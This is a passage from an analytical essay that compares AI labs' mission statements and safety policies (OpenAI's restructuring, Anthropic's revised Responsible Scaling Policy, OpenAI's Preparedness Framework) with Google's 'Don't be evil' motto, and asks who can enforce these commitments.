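OpenAI's legal purpose has also changed, though that happened earlier. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes what appears to be an older certificate, in which OpenAI promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The sentence about all of humanity does not include that promise.

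### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated about $44 million, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its founding mission. His lawyer rejected the attorneys general's agreement when it was announced, saying the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

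The case reached a jury in Oakland in May 2026. The jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The judge then dismissed the case. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so neither side can cite the verdict on that question.

Dorff had seen only Musk's lawsuit and the attorneys general as ways to enforce the mission. The verdict makes the attorneys general more important. In response to a records request, California's attorney general told Bracy's coalition of nonprofits that the investigation of OpenAI was continuing. By July 2026 OpenAI had filed its first paperwork to sell shares to the public, which could expose it to the small shareholders Hart and Zingales had in mind.

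### How good is the comparison?

OpenAI's language matches Google's well. Altman opened his May 2025 letter by writing that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be", much as Page and Brin had told investors that Google was not a conventional company. Both companies started with broad statements of good intentions and later removed some of the more specific parts.

Google could rewrite its code of conduct on its own, but OpenAI could restructure only if two attorneys general didn't object, and they made it drop the central part of its plan, which was to end the nonprofit's control. They had this power because OpenAI's founders had set it up as a charity, and a state can enforce a charity's purpose but not a company's motto.

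But OpenAI also moved further from where it started than Google did. Google was always a business, whereas OpenAI had promised to cap investors' profits and withhold AGI from them. It gave up both promises with the attorneys general's consent, which shows that a legally enforceable purpose protects a commitment only if officials are willing to enforce it.

The restructuring changed who can make OpenAI put safety first. Neither the restructuring nor the tax form that critics cite shows whether OpenAI's products have become less safe.

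Using Google as a precedent at all also creates a selection problem. Critics chose the case knowing how it turned out, and it is famous because the motto makes Google's failures so easy to mock. A case picked this way can show that a company may keep its motto while withdrawing more specific promises, and it can suggest what to look for elsewhere, but it can't show how often missions fail. Measuring that would require listing companies with declared missions before knowing what became of them, then counting the failures. Olson's other examples, Facebook and Twitter, don't help, because they were chosen for the same reason.

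Some companies do seem to keep their missions. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research on companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe than in the United States. The findings are mixed, but they suggest that these companies resist pressure for profit better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers. Ebrahim's example is The Philadelphia Inquirer, a public benefit corporation owned by a nonprofit institute. OpenAI's Foundation has less of this separation because Altman runs the company and sits on both boards.

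## Have AI labs' safety commitments gone the same way?

Two attorneys general could have blocked OpenAI's restructuring, but AI labs can rewrite their safety policies without outside approval, as Google did with its code of conduct. Changes to Anthropic's policy are the easiest to check because the company keeps the old versions online. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021, and it now competes with OpenAI and Google. In September 2023 it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which set out the safeguards its models would need as they grew more capable.

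### The pledge to pause

The core of Anthropic's 2023 policy, as restated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was a promise not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels".

Anthropic set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, and matched them to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It pledged to hold back any model that crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels, which covered the most dangerous models, largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

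The policy still influenced what Anthropic built. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite, it credited the old version with pushing it to develop classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company put ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first RSP. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, though its rivals' policies are public.

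Anthropic also loosened the policy in small steps. In October 2024 it doubled the interval between full evaluations to six months, after admitting that it had finished its latest round three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had models at the level below. In May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. Anthropic logged each change and gave a reason, but all three made the policy easier to comply with.

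### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic issued version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote that it could not commit to the industry standards alone. For itself, it promised:

- a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which are "not hard commitments"
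- a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers its models pose and whether the benefits justify them
- an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, if Anthropic has cut important information from the public version
- delays to development and release in two situations that depend on competitors

Anthropic will delay if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards and its own are worse. Neither rule applies when the leading labs are close in capability and one of them is careless, which is when pausing would hurt Anthropic most.

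Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own commitments when it comes to AI that could double the pace of AI progress. It recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself commits to ambitious security research, detailed records of its own AI development and systematic tests of its models, but it does not guarantee that the result will be safe.

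Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In the July version, Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where the competitor rules did not apply. It also gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust can now request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers.

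Staff lost some access over the same period. In February Anthropic promised unredacted Risk Reports to its regular-clearance staff. By July it promised unredacted copies to "at least 200" employees and minimally redacted copies to the rest. At Google, employees who knew what the company was doing had been the main people who held it to its motto.

Anthropic has kept some of its new promises. It published a long *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met one goal almost three months early. Anthropic had set itself the goal of becoming at least as good at finding ways round its own chemical and biological weapons safeguards as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined, and it also judged for itself whether it had met that goal.

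A harder case arose in November, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, basing this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

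The old pledge depended on what a particular model could do, so it might not have required a pause at that point either. But it would have required one if the next model had reached the capability threshold before the safeguards were ready. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic would have to delay that model only if the company were clearly ahead of its rivals or if those rivals were all careful.

### The argument from competition

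Anthropic's main reason for the change was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If one developer stopped while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

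Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and it doubted that any company could meet the highest security standards without their help.

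These are real difficulties, but Anthropic had foreseen some of them. By its own account, it made the pledge in 2023 knowing that it would probably be unable to meet the later safety levels alone, and hoping that governments would have stepped in by then. It feared a situation in which a careful developer paused while reckless ones advanced, but it withdrew the commitment before facing that situation, which it conceded in version 3.0 "has not yet arisen".

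Every other lab can make the same argument. If each one declines to pause because the others won't, none of them pauses, even if all would prefer to. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem and says governments or other third parties should set the rules.

Anthropic could have escaped the pledge more quietly by setting requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5 that it was sure to meet, since it had never properly defined those levels. That would have technically kept the pledge, but Anthropic wrote that it had considered this option and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

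Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, read an early draft. He told TIME that the change was understandable but showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode" because methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without the fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never reach a point at which anyone has to raise the alarm.

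### How closely does this resemble Google's motto?

Some readers responded to the news by citing Google's motto. Ortutay (2026) made a similar comparison in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, written for the Associated Press as Anthropic prepared its share offering, and noted that Google's words in 2004 were not legally binding. The RSP is also voluntary. Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law, so it can weaken the RSP without changing that framework.

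Google's 2025 rewriting of its AI Principles is a closer match than "Don't be evil", because Anthropic also dropped a fixed limit in favor of weighing benefits against harms. Anthropic replaced its rule about when to stop with a Risk Report explaining whether benefits justify risks. Its chief executive and one other officer usually make the final decision, but the board and the Trust must also approve it if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway.

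But Anthropic revised its policy much more openly than Google did. Google didn't announce its 2018 edit or acknowledge the promises it dropped in 2025. Anthropic published a numbered version on the day it took effect, explained its reasons at length and kept the old text available. However, its announcement doesn't mention pausing, which was the main commitment lost in the revision.

The old pledge was also specific enough for outsiders to see what had been dropped. It would have been harder to show that Google had stopped trying not to be evil. Because it is easier to accuse a company of breaking a precise promise than a vague one, critics who count only visible retreats will tend to be hardest on the labs that made the clearest commitments.

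### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Earlier, in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

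Those conditions make the clause better than quietly weakening a commitment, and anyone who read the policy knew about the clause in advance. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. The clause also lets the least careful developer give the others a reason to lower their standards.

OpenAI's safety teams have been less stable than its policy. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a "superalignment" team that would work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team within a year. In February 2026 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had also closed its mission alignment team, a small group that explained the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI described this as a routine reorganisation and moved the members to other work. Closing a team doesn't prove that its work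 has stopped, but dissolving the superalignment team was the more serious retreat because OpenAI had promised it a specific share of computing power.

### Who can enforce the missions?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the legal structures of three leading AI developers. Lévesque wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power. All three developers say they serve humanity, but different people can hold each one to that commitment.

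| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses the board | Outside check on the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit company | Alphabet's shareholders, with Page and Brin holding most votes | None specific to the mission |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Two attorneys general, through signed commitments |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority | The Trust, through the board, and shareholders in court |

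Anthropic's Trust, like the OpenAI Foundation, lets people without a financial interest choose directors. The trustees could in principle replace a board majority that neglected safety, but they can't veto a change to the RSP, because the board only has to consult them. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, according to Anthropic's 2023 description of it. Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) points out that nobody has yet tested these arrangements under stress.

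OpenAI's more elaborate arrangement may not be working well either. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reported early signs that the Foundation was supervising the company less closely than the attorneys general had intended, and that it might lack the staff and access to supervise it as they intended. The group acknowledged that much of the relevant information was not public.

Anthropic's public benefit status gives its directors some protection. Gadinis told Ortutay that Twitter's directors could not lawfully have refused Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 just because they thought he would run the site badly. A public benefit charter is meant to let directors refuse in such cases, but it doesn't oblige them to. Anthropic also has wide discretion over how to measure its success, and its 2026 *Public Benefit Report* is a self-assessment with a closing commentary from the Trust.

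Lévesque concludes that all three companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". In an abstract of the report, she adds that going public will weaken the incentive to put the mission first but give activists new tools through shareholder votes and securities law. Anthropic's November filing may be an early example. Because the company was amending its prospectus, investors learned that it had reached a safety threshold.

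### Promises kept at a cost

Lévesque's conclusion is too sweeping. Two days after publishing version 3.0, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to allow any lawful use of Claude. It would not give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

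The refusal had some commercial benefits. Within days, Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also believes that good conduct helps the company hire, much as Paul Graham predicted it would for Google. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them. But Anthropic couldn't have known that the publicity would outweigh the loss of government business.

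The dispute also weakens the argument from competition, which holds that lone sacrifices are pointless. Anthropic refused even though it could easily have predicted that a rival would step in. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, so the refusal did little to keep AI out of the military's hands. A long pause in training would probably cost Anthropic much more than losing one group of customers, and that difference may explain the two decisions better than the argument from competition does.

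Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He is not a neutral source, but he gave another example on 30 November 2026. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It did so while trying to win over investors, and nine months after dropping its firm commitment to pause.

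The pause is narrower than the old pledge, which covered training as well as release. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but he gives no test for deciding that. The promise therefore depends on what the company's leaders believe, which is much the same weakness Google's motto had when Sergey Brin decided what counted as evil.

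### Rules for every lab

If competition is why labs retreat, rules that bind all of them should help. In autumn 2026 Amodei called for democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI development together, and Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed the call. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements:

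- mandatory risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators working inside the labs
- speed limits on AI that improves itself
- government control over the pace of the most advanced work

Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. Speed limits on AI development might include a wait of 60 to 90 days before labs could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. A lab that obeyed such a rule would not fall behind domestic rivals, because they would have to wait too.

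David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. Established labs can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than newcomers can, and a limit on the pace of progress might keep the leaders ahead. Anthropic had tried to answer part of this objection in version 3.0 of its RSP by recommending that smaller developers be spared unnecessary compliance costs. A delay before using much stronger models would also mainly affect the companies that have them.

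Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported in October that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about a bill Anthropic had drafted, because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, objected that the industry's rival proposals for open AI and for safe AI both leave its power intact.

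The charge of self-interest is a good reason not to let the labs write the details of common rules, but it doesn't make such rules a bad idea, since a rule that benefits a company can also protect the public. American legislation would also leave foreign competitors free to continue, and Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He therefore wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Until the two countries reach an agreement, American labs could still cite Chinese competition as a reason to weaken their commitments.
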